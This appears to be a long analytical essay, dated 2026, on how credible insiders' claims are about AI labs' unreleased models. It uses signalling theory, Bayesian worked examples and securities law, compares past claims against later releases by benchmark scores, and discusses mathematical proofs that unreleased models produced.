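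Neither Coxon nor Hubinger was making a claim about the lead. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that Hubinger said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future ones. But a colleague with the same fears who talks to a reporter about an unreleased model could overstate its power without being dishonest, because frightened people tend to remember the most alarming results and forget the tasks that the model failed.

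It is also hard to tell which way an employee's financial interest points when they hold shares in the company. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on 19 November 2026, the company's first day on the stock market. The value of the rest still depended on the share price. Five days after the listing, Mills published claims by anonymous staff that the companies' best models might never be safe to release. An investor might buy Anthropic's shares on hearing that it has far more powerful models, or sell them on hearing that it can't offer those models to customers. Mills's readers also don't know which of her sources held shares.

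### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, true or false, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey. In their model, an informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The speaker can lie freely, unlike the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, who could stay silent but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats these two assumptions as extremes with many cases in between. Insiders' remarks about the lead are usually close to cheap talk.

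A simple version of the model assumes, as before, that a lab's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. Listeners want to estimate the lead accurately. The lab wants them to overestimate it by *b* months, and the lab's loss grows with the square of the difference between their estimate and the one it wants them to have.

Suppose *b* is one month. If listeners accepted any number at face value, a lab with a four-month lead would claim five. Listeners would learn to subtract a month, the lab would then claim six, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

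Vague statements can still be informative. Suppose the lab says "short" when its lead is under four months and "long" when it is over four. Listeners who understand this will guess the middle of each range, which is two months for "short" and eight for "long". A lab with a lead of exactly four months would like them to believe five, which is equally far from two and eight, so it does not care which word it uses. With a shorter lead it prefers "short", because "long" would make listeners overestimate the lead by more than it wants. With a longer lead it prefers "long", so in either case it has no reason to lie.

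More generally, each range has to be 4*b* months wider than the one below it. At best, the lab can convey the following:

| How far the lab wants to exaggerate | Leads that listeners can tell apart |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Every lead exactly |
| Half a month | 0–2, 2–6 and 6–12 months |
| 1 month | 0–4 and 4–12 months |
| 3 months or more | None |

The last row has no room for a second range, which would have to be at least 12 months wider than the first. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. A speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything, but if their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing.

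In the model, a speaker's interests can keep claims vague even when nothing is confidential. Even if OpenAI's lawyers let Altman say whatever he liked, "we have better models" might be the most he could credibly tell people who know he is raising money.

A claim's weight also depends on who is listening. Suppose a lab wants investors to think its lead is three months longer than it is and regulators to think it is two months shorter, and cares equally about both. Investors shouldn't believe anything it tells them about its lead in a private meeting. But if it makes one public statement that both groups hear, the two motives mostly cancel, and the lab does best when listeners overestimate its lead by only half a month. According to the table, it can then credibly say which of three ranges its lead falls in. So a speaker with conflicting motives may be more informative in public than a speaker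 with only one motive.

Nearly all such claims carry some risk for the speaker, since a boast about a coming model can embarrass the company if the model disappoints people who try it. That risk restrains someone who promises a release soon more than someone who calls an unnamed model "far more powerful" and gives no date.

### A worked case with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a particular statement should change a listener's mind. If *L* means that the lead exceeds six months and *S* means that the speaker makes the statement, the rule is

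P(*L* | *S*) = P(*S* | *L*) P(*L*) / [P(*S* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*S* | not *L*) P(not *L*)].

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's internal models are more than six months ahead of its public ones. The chief executive, who is raising money, would boast of a lead that long with probability 0.8 if it exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. In 1,000 such cases, the lead would exceed six months in 300, and the executive would boast in 240 of them. The executive would also boast in 350 of the other 700. So 240 of the 590 boasts would be true, and hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to 41%.

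Now suppose the speaker loses something if people believe in a large lead, perhaps because regulators are likely to delay the company's next product. This speaker admits to a large lead with probability 0.4 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. In 1,000 cases there would be 120 true admissions and 35 false ones, which raises the estimate to 77%. Even when the lead is real, the admission is less common than the executive's boast, but it is better evidence because it is eight times as likely when the lead is real as when it isn't, while the boast is only 1.6 times as likely.

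The result depends heavily on judging the speaker's motives correctly, as three variations show:

| Statement | Probability if the lead exceeds six months | Probability if it doesn't | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boast by someone who gains from it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Statement against interest | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% |
| Apparent statement against interest, with a hidden motive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
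| Boast by someone who would boast anyway | 0.8 | 0.8 | 30% |
| No boast from the executive in the first row | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15% |

A motive lowers the weight of a claim but does not show that the claim is false. A speaker who would boast in any circumstances leaves the listener at 30%. To go below 30%, the listener would need a reason to think that the company boasts more often when its lead is small, for example to hide that it has fallen behind. This is possible, and someone might suspect it of OpenAI after Gemini 3, but they would need separate evidence for it.

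The last row may fit Chen better, because he claimed only to have matched Google. But the 15% is too low if he was not free to mention a stronger model.

### How much do two dozen sources add?

The weight of the Axios report depends on how many of the 24 people behind it had used the models or seen test results themselves. If each had found out separately that the internal models were far ahead, and each account was only as good as the executive's boast, together they would raise the estimate from 30% to over 99.99%. If they were all repeating one rumour, their accounts would count as only one, and the estimate would be 41%. The right estimate is presumably somewhere in between.

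Agreement between staff at rival companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, counts for more because they don't attend the same internal meetings, so a single office rumour is less likely to explain what both groups say. With the illustrative figures, two independent boasts raise the estimate to 52%, and two independent statements against interest raise it to 96%.

However, the two groups were describing different models, and this calculation treats them as witnesses to the same fact. A large lead at Anthropic is only indirect evidence of one at OpenAI, though it is some evidence, because the companies use similar methods and have often released comparable models at about the same time. The groups also aren't fully independent, because researchers move between the companies, as Coxon did, have friends at both and read the same alarming posts.

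It isn't obvious whether to treat Mills's sources as boasting or as speaking against their interests. They risked their jobs, which suggests they were sincere. But an employee who leaks a mistaken belief takes much the same risk as one who leaks an accurate one, so the risk is weaker evidence that they were right. Many of them also wanted the companies to be more careful, and an alarming description of the models served that aim. Their claims probably deserve more weight than an executive's boast and much less than the 77% case.

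### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Some critics think that frightening claims about AI are a form of marketing. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies hoping to be the most valuable in history need to be selling its most powerful technology. On this view, customers will assume that a product that could wipe out civilisation can also manage their email. Serazio accepts that a warning can be accurate and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

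Richard Seymour makes a related argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the danger gives conscientious people a reason to build the technology themselves, before less scrupulous people do. If he is right, a sincere warning can help a company raise money just as well as a cynical one.

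The most detailed reply is Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He lists three motives that critics allege: making the product sound impressive, distracting people from present harms, and getting rules that only large companies can satisfy. He points to people without those motives who give the same warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon probably gave up millions too. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

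This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weak evidence of the size of the lead. The academics in the survey could not see the labs' unreleased models. If Amodei would have warned about AI whatever models his company had, his warnings are like the fourth row of the table and can't show whether the lead is large now. The same applies to Hubinger, who Newton says has been posting similar warnings for years.

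Warnings can also hurt a company. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, he cited the companies' leaders, who "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology". In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and such a delay can cost revenue. Axios also cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another investor found them credible. If warnings reliably helped companies raise money, investors would probably welcome them.

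Critics can answer that a large company may survive regulation better than its smaller rivals and can recover lost revenue later. These answers are plausible for rules about audits and risk assessments, which Amodei supports, but much less plausible for an outright ban on what the company is trying to build.

The people arguing about motives have interests of their own. Newton, who calls AI companies flawed messengers but thinks people should take their warnings seriously, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Alexander wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. On the other side, Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that much of the campaign to portray AI safety as a corporate "psyop" comes from industry insiders and political groups that want AI left unregulated. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, just as Altman's need for money does not show that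 he lacked better models.

### What the law says about misleading investors

Companies have less freedom in what they say when investors are relying on it. The main American rule is Rule 10b-5, published in the eCFR as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. It prohibits "any person" from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, or from leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

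The rule also covers companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, so OpenAI can break it by deceiving someone who buys its shares privately. Listing increases the risk because far more people then buy shares every day, and any of them might sue.

The rule covers some claims about the lead much better than others. An executive who tells investors that an internal model scored 90% on a test, when it scored 60%, has misstated a fact. A claim like "We have better models" is harder to challenge, because courts often hold that no reasonable investor would rely on a company's vague optimism. The rule also doesn't generally require a company to reveal how large its lead is, unless its silence would make its other statements misleading.

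Under a rule known as the safe harbour, a listed company is usually protected from private lawsuits over a forecast if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, says the rule covers spoken and written forecasts, but only by public companies, and excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) give managers' earnings forecasts as a case where lying may carry little penalty because of the safe harbour. The law therefore gives a listed company more latitude with a forecast such as "We will release this model in six months" than with a claim about the present such as "this model can already do the work of an engineer".

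Companies tend to say less where the safe harbour doesn't apply. Rose observes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies do not share projections in their initial public offerings. The threat of a lawsuit can thus make statements to investors more honest but also less frequent.

By December 2026, most frontier labs belonged to listed companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta had been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI was apparently still private. It had filed confidentially for a listing by June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), and in August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner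 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, partly tests the charge that such claims are marketing. State of AI had argued in September that warning about extinction had so far had few consequences for Anthropic but would now have legal ones, and it expected the company to recast those warnings as ordinary business risks such as regulation and damage to its reputation. The prospectus did contain plenty of such language, but *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

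The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of how worried the company was, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They came to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

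Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's filing to sell shares mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to make the company sound normal. This suggests that talk of extinction is not a good sales pitch. Mowshowitz also reports that recursive self-improvement was central to the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Shareholders therefore have good reason to want to hear that the internal models are improving quickly, and Anthropic's executives now have to be more careful about how they say so. The anonymous employees who spoke to Mills face much less legal pressure, because an investor would struggle to sue someone whose name and exact words have not been published.

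## How have earlier claims held up against what was later released?

A speaker's motives matter less once the model is released, because people can compare it with the claim. The comparison needs four facts: what the speaker claimed, what the company had that day, when the public got something as good, and how much better the company's model was than the public models of the time. Most of the claims checked this way were literally true. Mira Murati's was too, but it badly misled anyone who used it to predict what OpenAI would do next.

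The capability scores in this section come from the version of Epoch AI's index based on data from 1 September 2026. They differ slightly from the figures given earlier. For example, Gemini 3 Pro now scores 153.1 instead of 154.0. Epoch finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year for conventional models and has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### GPT-4 as a baseline

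None of the insider claims collected here dates from the months when OpenAI had GPT-4 and the public did not, so we can use GPT-4 to test the method but not any insider's accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the month the model finished training, about seven months before its public release on 14 March 2023. The six months mentioned earlier is therefore slightly too short, counting from the end of training.

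In the meantime, OpenAI's best publicly available models were versions of GPT-3.5, including the one in ChatGPT. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch's index, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113.0. At 6 points a year, that difference is more than two years of progress. Someone who took ChatGPT for the state of the art in January 2023 was judging AI by a model far weaker than one OpenAI had finished training five months earlier.

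However, the GPT-4 model OpenAI had in August differed somewhat from the one it released in March. OpenAI distinguishes an early version, trained to follow instructions, from the launch version, which it trained further to be helpful and harmless. It also used ChatGPT data to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and probably did some of that work after ChatGPT launched in November. OpenAI was still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March. Counting from the finished product would give a lead of a few days, which is far too short, since OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts to test the GPT-4 models in August.

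### Murati's "not that far ahead"

When Murati spoke, probably on 11 June 2024, the best public model on Epoch's index was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 128.8. Three months later, on 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scores 135.8. The 7-point difference was more than a year's progress at the pace of the time, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

The best evidence in Murati's favour is OpenAI's later releases, apart from its reasoning models. It updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024, and neither update scored even one point higher than the May version. Its next clearly better conventional model, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, more than eight months after she spoke. If OpenAI had had a much stronger conventional model ready in June, it would hardly have spent the rest of the year selling small updates. Fortune reported in October that staff had grumbled that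 o1's September release was premature, so the reasoning model was presumably not ready in June either.

The evidence against her claim begins a year earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI's researchers confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and wondering how to alert people.

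This account was written from memory three years later, in an essay that argues for extreme caution, but other evidence supports the date. In the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had bet on reasoning "more than two years ago", when few people thought it was a good idea. Buck and Anders trace o1 to "Q*", a project that existed by November 2023.

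Murati was chief technology officer and almost certainly knew about this work. In her defence, being confident in a method is different from having a model, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI's large training runs still sometimes surprise the people who run them. But she had used the small lead to argue that the public could prepare for advanced AI by trying models close to the labs' best. Some of her colleagues had believed for about a year that a different kind of training would produce much better reasoning, and nobody could have learned that from using GPT-4o.

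The Decoder took Murati at her word and inferred that no major leap was imminent, adding that language models had made no significant progress in logic since GPT-4. Within three months OpenAI was selling a model whose main advance was in logic. Murati's remark was right about finished models but misleading about methods, which mattered more to anyone planning for the following year.

She was also comparing with what people could use for free. Free users waited longer than three months, because OpenAI initially offered o1-preview only to paying customers. They had a model that matched o1-preview by 20 January 2025 at the latest, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for free, which scores 139.7.

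### Three vaguer claims

Miles Brundage's October 2024 remark that there was no large gap looks somewhat doubtful. The best public score then was 136.6, for the small reasoning model o1-mini. The full o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December, scores 142.7. That six-point gain is about five months of progress at the faster pace, but it reached the public in about two months, so OpenAI presumably had much of the improvement when Brundage wrote. However, he never said what he would count as a large gap, and some people would not consider this one large.

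Sam Altman's denial in January 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI has held up, as far as releases can show. OpenAI's next major models, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, scored 147.1 and 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both scores are close to Epoch's linear trend for the best reasoning models. If OpenAI had already had AGI in January, it would probably have released a model well above that trend by August, unless it was hiding everything it had learned from the system.

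Altman's claim in August 2025 to have better models than GPT-5 is too vague to judge. The next two major OpenAI models in Epoch's table are GPT-5 Pro, from October, and GPT-5.1, from November. They score 150.3 and 149.6, about the same as GPT-5. GPT-5.2, which was clearly better, followed on 11 December, four months after he spoke. The models he had in mind may have been too expensive ever to sell, as he implied, or better mainly at mathematics. They may also have been early versions of GPT-5.2, though that would mean the public waited four months for a rise of 3 points.

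### The olympiad model

Alexander Wei's statement of 19 July 2025 looks easier to test, because it included OpenAI's plan to release nothing as good at mathematics as its experimental olympiad model for several months. OpenAI seems to have kept to that plan. GPT-5 came out 19 days after the statement, without the experimental model. At the end of August, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) still described the model as months from release. Some time after GPT-5's launch, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek promised a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

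It is much harder to say when the wait ended. Tworek promised an improved successor, so the July model itself may never have gone on sale. Repeating the original test on later models would not settle this, because they could have learned the six problems and their solutions from the internet. A newer olympiad would be a fair test only if OpenAI also ran the July model on it.

GPT-5.2, released nearly five months after Wei announced the July model, is a candidate for the first OpenAI release to match it, but its score on the 2025 AIME, an easier American mathematics contest, cannot show that it did. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 got 99%, but the two models it beat had already reached 96%. The AIME also asks only for a number, whereas Wei's model wrote proofs, which three former olympiad medallists graded, according to his thread, reproduced by Willison.

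The lead was at least new. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes three people reaching the result in two months. OpenAI told the public almost at once, whereas it had kept the idea behind o1 to itself for a year. The model was also a research experiment, so secrecy isn't needed to explain several months of further work before a release.

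### Chen's parity with Gemini 3

Chen made his claim in a podcast interview a few days after Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the podcast appeared on 1 December. OpenAI released its next general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, about three weeks after the interview. Several groups tested it against Gemini 3 Pro.

*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports that the two models tied at 73 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. After Artificial Analysis made the index harder, GPT-5.2 led by two points, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists results on individual tests.

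| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 153.3 | 153.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index, older version | 73 | 73 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.0 | 50 | 48 |
| Artificial Analysis coding index | 62 | 62 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 52.9% | 31.1% |
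| VideoMMMU, questions about videos | 85.9% | 87.6% |

Except on the abstract puzzles, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same, and they did so with similar inference budgets. Running the Artificial Analysis tests cost $1,294 with GPT-5.2 at its highest setting and $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI could have improved its model in the three weeks between the interview and the release, especially after Altman declared a "code red" over Gemini 3 on 1 December. But that is a short time, and OpenAI's leaders were making similar claims in private. The Information reported that Altman told colleagues the coming reasoning model was "ahead" of Gemini 3 in internal tests. In late November, Chen had told some colleagues about a model codenamed Garlic, which was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at coding and reasoning. If anything, Chen told the public slightly less than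 he told his staff.

Chen also predicted that OpenAI would release these models soon and could follow them with better ones. Both predictions came true, the second by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 scored 156.5. His claim has held up best of those covered here, probably because it was modest and he named a public model for anyone to compare against.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's documents date the Mythos models unusually well. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview puts the model's first internal use on 24 February, fifteen weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale. Outsiders could read the model's test results six weeks after that first use, when Anthropic published the card.

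Fable 5 is a reasonable choice as the first public model to match what Anthropic's staff were using in February. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that chosen partners got Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised Fable 5 as making "Mythos-level capabilities available to all customers". For ordinary work, Fable 5 was therefore probably slightly better than the model staff had in February.

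The leaked March draft, however, claimed a lead in hacking. Fable 5 did not end that lead, because Anthropic passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The claim seems to have been right when Anthropic wrote it, at least in comparison with public models, since the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that no earlier model it tested had completed.

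The public may have had a model of similar general ability before Anthropic released one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and it scores 161.7 on Epoch's index, within a point of Fable 5's 162.5. By that measure, Anthropic's lead over publicly available models lasted about eight weeks, compared with the fifteen weeks that its own customers waited.

Logan Graham forecast that rivals would release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days later, so his forecast was far too long for general ability. But Graham was talking mainly about hacking, and the standard version, GPT-5.5, completed one simulated attack half as often as the newer Mythos checkpoint. His forecast may have been too long for hacking too, depending on how similar the abilities have to be.

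Anthropic literally kept to its plan not to make Mythos Preview generally available, because Fable 5 was a different model with stronger safeguards. But anyone who took the plan to mean a long wait for such abilities would have been wrong, because the public got them within nine weeks.

### The verdicts

| Claim | Existed internally by | Public equal | Gap from internal date | Gap from claim | Verdict |
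|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim; GPT-4 as baseline | August 2022 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | None | None |
| Murati, June 2024: internal models not far ahead | Method by mid-2023; project by November 2023 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | About 14 months from the method; 10 from the project | 3 months | Right about finished models, misleading about methods |
| Brundage, October 2024: no large gap | Unknown | o1, 17 December 2024 | Unknown | About 2 months | Too vague, but doubtful |
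| Altman, January 2025: no AGI | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Right, as far as releases show |
| Wei, July 2025: no equal on sale for several months | July 2025 | Unclear; GPT-5.2 is a candidate | Perhaps 5 months | Perhaps 5 months | Plan apparently kept; length of lead unknown |
| Altman, August 2025: better models than GPT-5 | Unknown | Perhaps GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Unknown | Perhaps 4 months | Too vague |
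| Chen, November 2025: parity with Gemini 3 | November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | At least 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | Right |
| Anthropic's draft, March 2026: Mythos far ahead in hacking | 24 February 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026, except in hacking | 15 weeks | About 11 weeks | Right, at least against public models |
| Graham, April 2026: similar rival models in 6 to 18 months | Not applicable | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026, in general ability | Not applicable | 16 days | Too long for general ability; unclear for hacking |

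### Claims that escape the test

This record probably makes insiders look more reliable than they are. Outsiders can check a claim only if the company later released the model or something comparable. If an executive boasts about a model that then disappoints, the company can quietly drop it, and nobody outside will be able to compare it with the boast. The claims that can be checked are therefore disproportionately about models that worked.

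Checking claims only against released models can also hide large leads. Anthropic never planned to sell its internal Model 2, so there may never be a release that shows how good it was in August 2026. If companies start keeping their strongest models for their own research, the models with the longest leads will be missing from a table like this. Denials of a large lead would then look more accurate than they should, because the evidence against them would stay internal.

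Released versions also differ from the ones that the speakers had. When OpenAI goes on training a model for several months before selling it, the release overstates what the company had at the start. This is unfair to Murati, since o1-preview in September was presumably better than whatever OpenAI was running in June. The error can also go the other way, as with o3, which solved over 25% of a set of advanced mathematics problems by OpenAI's count in December 2024 and about 10% when Epoch tested the model in April, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*

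Companies also choose their release dates, and their earlier statements may influence that choice. Chen had said publicly that a model as good as Gemini 3 was coming soon, so a long delay would have embarrassed OpenAI. A forecast is easier to get right when the forecaster can help make it come true than when it is about other companies, as Graham's was.

### Is there a trend?

Four intervals measured in different ways are too few to establish a trend, although the dates alone suggest that the wait has become shorter. It was about seven months for GPT-4, counted from the end of training; ten for o1, counted from when the project was first known to exist; and three and a half for Mythos, counted from when staff first used it. The three weeks for GPT-5.2 are a minimum, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it had the model before Chen mentioned it.

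There is good reason to expect shorter waits, though. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after release, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new best model appeared about every seven or eight weeks. This supports Buck and Anders's view that OpenAI can probably no longer delay a release for as long as it delayed GPT-4's.

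Competition has made each release less of a surprise. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than GPT-3.5, and o1-preview scored about 6 points higher than the best public model the day before. For GPT-5.2 and Fable 5, the gain was less than one point. The gains measure how crowded the frontier has become, but a company could produce the same pattern by releasing small improvements while keeping a much better model internal. Delaney and Acharya expected something like that in August 2025, arguing that companies would have less reason to sell a model as it became more useful for their own research.

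The kind of model seems to affect the delay before public release at least as much as the year does. The longest delay was for o1, which used a new method. Mythos alarmed its makers, and a public model that matched it took fifteen weeks to appear, even though rivals were releasing models quickly in 2026. GPT-5.2, a more ordinary improvement released under heavy competitive pressure, may have come out faster than either.

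A shorter wait also does not mean a smaller lead in ability, because models now improve faster. Epoch's index was rising 6 points a year at the time of GPT-4, so that model's seven-month wait amounts to 3.5 points of progress. At the more recent rate of 14 points a year, the fifteen weeks between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5 amount to about 4 points.

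## What do results from unreleased models prove?

For most of the time since 2023, outsiders could check a claim about an internal model only by waiting for a release. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing mathematics that their unreleased models had produced. Anyone with the right training or software can check a proof, and its correctness doesn't depend on what its publisher stood to gain, so this evidence avoids most of the problems with executives' boasts and anonymous leaks. Mills, whose sources called the internal models "far more powerful", cites the results as a public display of that power. The results show that the models are powerful, but someone would also have to find out what the public models can do to show that the internal ones are much more powerful.

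### The results of autumn 2026

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

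*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% it supplied a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI had repaired 14 of the proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research at this level. Retraction Watch noted in *‘Give this paper a good review’* that OpenAI had also withdrawn three papers within a day of posting them.

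The most striking paper is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. Tim Santens, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

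Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition on a list holds, with each condition involving at most three variables. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). OpenAI's refutation included a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) by Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

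Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. He said the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and that the millions of lines of Lean code he published verify it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

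### What a checked proof establishes

A computer-checked proof shows, without anyone having to trust the company, that the formal statement in the code is true and that a system able to produce the proof existed by the day of publication. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for OpenAI's results. This should be easy for the zeta function paper, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. If an October result has no complete Lean certificate, mathematicians have to check the proof themselves, and some of these proofs may be wrong.

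The "system" includes more than the model, though: the computing power the company used, the software that coordinated the agents, and the people who chose the problem and wrote the prompts. A better result may come from any of these.

OpenAI spent far more on running its models for some results than for others. In September, it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity (a point where a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite) in a finite time. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars" on the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The October results needed, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 per result. These cheaper results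 are better evidence of a better model, because the September result may owe much to a budget that no ordinary customer has. The zeta function paper is an exception among the October results. OpenAI said that it did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it cost far more.

The number of attempts also matters, because a company can make a model look stronger by publishing only its successes. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Willison complained that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent similar sums on without finding a solution, and he also wanted to see the prompts. In October, OpenAI disclosed the 4,000 problems but published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

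Human guidance is the hardest of these to judge. Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and the finished proof does not show how many of the ideas were his. Anthropic makes a much stronger claim for the 3-SAT algorithm, that it had "no human input", but this is the company's own account and covers only the core algorithm.

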